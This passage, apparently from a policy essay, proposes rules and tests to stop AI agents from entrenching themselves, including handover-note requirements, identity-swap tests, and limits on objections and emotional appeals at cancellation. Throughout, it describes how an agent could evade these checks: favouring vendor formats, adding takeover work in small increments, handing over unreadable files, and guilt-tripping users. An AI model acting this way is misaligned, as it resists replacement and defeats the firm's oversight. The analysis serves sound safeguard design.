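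In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. The system does not use race as an input, but race affects which high school an applicant attends. If an applicant's race had been different, their school and predicted grade could have been different too, so the prediction is unfair by this definition.

Swapping only the name on a product is a narrower test, because it leaves in place everything else that follows from who the vendor is, such as a file format that only the vendor's software can open. An agent could pass this test and still favour its vendor by giving extra marks for that format. Changing everything that follows from the vendor's identity would expose this favouritism, but it would also stop the agent from considering the vendor's security record. Someone therefore still has to decide which differences between vendors the agent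 may consider.

Finding something to swap is harder when the complaint is about missing notes. A tester could tell the agent that the next maintainer will be a fresh copy of itself, then repeat the task with a rival's model as the maintainer. If neither remembers the work, both need the same notes. An agent that wrote notes only for its own copy would fail, but one that withheld them from every successor would pass, as would agents that leave them out from habit or to save money.

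A swap can't detect a fault that doesn't depend on who benefits, however much that fault costs the firm, so it doesn't work as a complete definition of entrenchment. Its advantage for recommendations and rankings is that two testers who use the same inputs and enough repetitions should get nearly the same result.

### Rules for workflows

None of the five definitions meets every requirement, but a rule doesn't need a complete definition. It can forbid one act that is easy to recognise and seldom necessary.

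For workflows, that act is delivering a system without handover notes. A bright-line rule could list what the notes must cover, such as what runs and when, which logins the system uses, what a person has to do each month, and the reason for each exception. The agent could check the notes against the list before delivery, and an auditor could do the same afterwards.

This rule would sometimes require notes that aren't worth writing, for example when the chance of replacing the matching program is below 16%. That would waste four hours at most, and the rule could exempt scripts that the firm will run once and delete. The rule would also fail to catch notes that have something under every heading but help nobody. Occasional handover tests would catch those.

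The design itself should be allowed only on a condition, such as the owner approving anything that a replacement would need more than 20 hours to take over. An agent could stay under this limit by adding 15 hours of takeover work with each change, so the limit should apply to the total added since the owner's last approval. This condition would delay some good designs, and the owner could still approve a design without knowing about a simpler alternative that the agent failed to describe.

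### Rules for code

A bright-line rule for clear code wouldn't work, because unclear code can too easily meet the measures that auditors could agree on.

A bright-line rule could instead forbid the agent from adding an exception without recording who or what called for it. This would wrongly block an emergency fix late on the last day of the month, when the figures are wrong and nobody knows why. The rule could allow such a fix if the agent marked it as unexplained and gave it an expiry date. The rule would not address duplicated or badly organised code.

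If the firm expects to use a program for years, the owner could accept it only if it passes a short handover test with a time limit. The owner would then reject some programs that are hard to change only because they solve a hard problem. Owners who don't want people to maintain the code, like the OpenAI team that left all its programming to Codex, could waive the test in writing.

### Rules for advice to use more AI

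An AI agent should be allowed to recommend handing it more work only under certain conditions, since a ban would also block correct recommendations. One condition could be a trial that compares the proposed arrangement with the current one.

Some good advice would fail this condition. A firm can't run a quick trial of work it does once a year, and it may not have time for one when its bookkeeper has just resigned. The condition would also miss cheaper options the agent never put forward, unless the person running the trial looked for them.

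A bright-line rule would work better here if it applied to the developer rather than the agent. It would forbid rewarding a model in training for upgrades, renewals or time spent using the product. The rule should exempt models that companies openly use as sales staff, since customers expect those to sell. It would miss a preference for the maker's products that the model had picked up by accident, but an identity swap might reveal that preference.

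Outsiders could enforce this rule only if they could see how the developer trained the model. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that developers and deployers are not currently required to disclose their conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so.

### Rules for discouraging alternatives

Bright-line rules can cover several ways of discouraging alternatives, because the evidence is in what the agent wrote. One rule could forbid an agent to make a factual claim about a rival without citing a current source that supports it. The rule should accept the agent's own logs as a source, because otherwise it would block a true warning if the only evidence was a failed import the agent had seen. It would still allow an agent to discourage switching with a page of migration risks in which every sentence was true.

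Another bright-line rule could require an agent to rank products the same way when a tester swaps their names. The rule would wrongly exclude a maker's reputation unless the customer had listed it as a criterion, and it would miss slanted criteria such as first-year cost.

Once the firm gives notice, the agent could have a fixed time to hand over its data and logins, and be allowed to object only once. The limit on objections would occasionally stop it from repeating an important warning that the controller had overlooked. An agent could also meet the deadline by handing over files that nobody else could read, but that would break the rule on handover notes.

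In office software, banning an agent from mentioning its own feelings or fate when it replies to a cancellation would rule out crude appeals to guilt. The ban would miss subtler appeals, such as a reminder of how much the agent and the controller had achieved together. It might also be wrong for a companion app, where a user may want an affectionate goodbye.

The agent should have only conditional permission to compare itself with rivals, because its comparison could be one-sided or leave out options. The controller would first choose the criteria, and a colleague would obtain the rivals' terms. This is too much trouble for a £20 subscription, so the firm should set a price below which the condition doesn't apply. Above that price, the comparison would still leave out a good rival that neither the controller nor her colleague had heard of.
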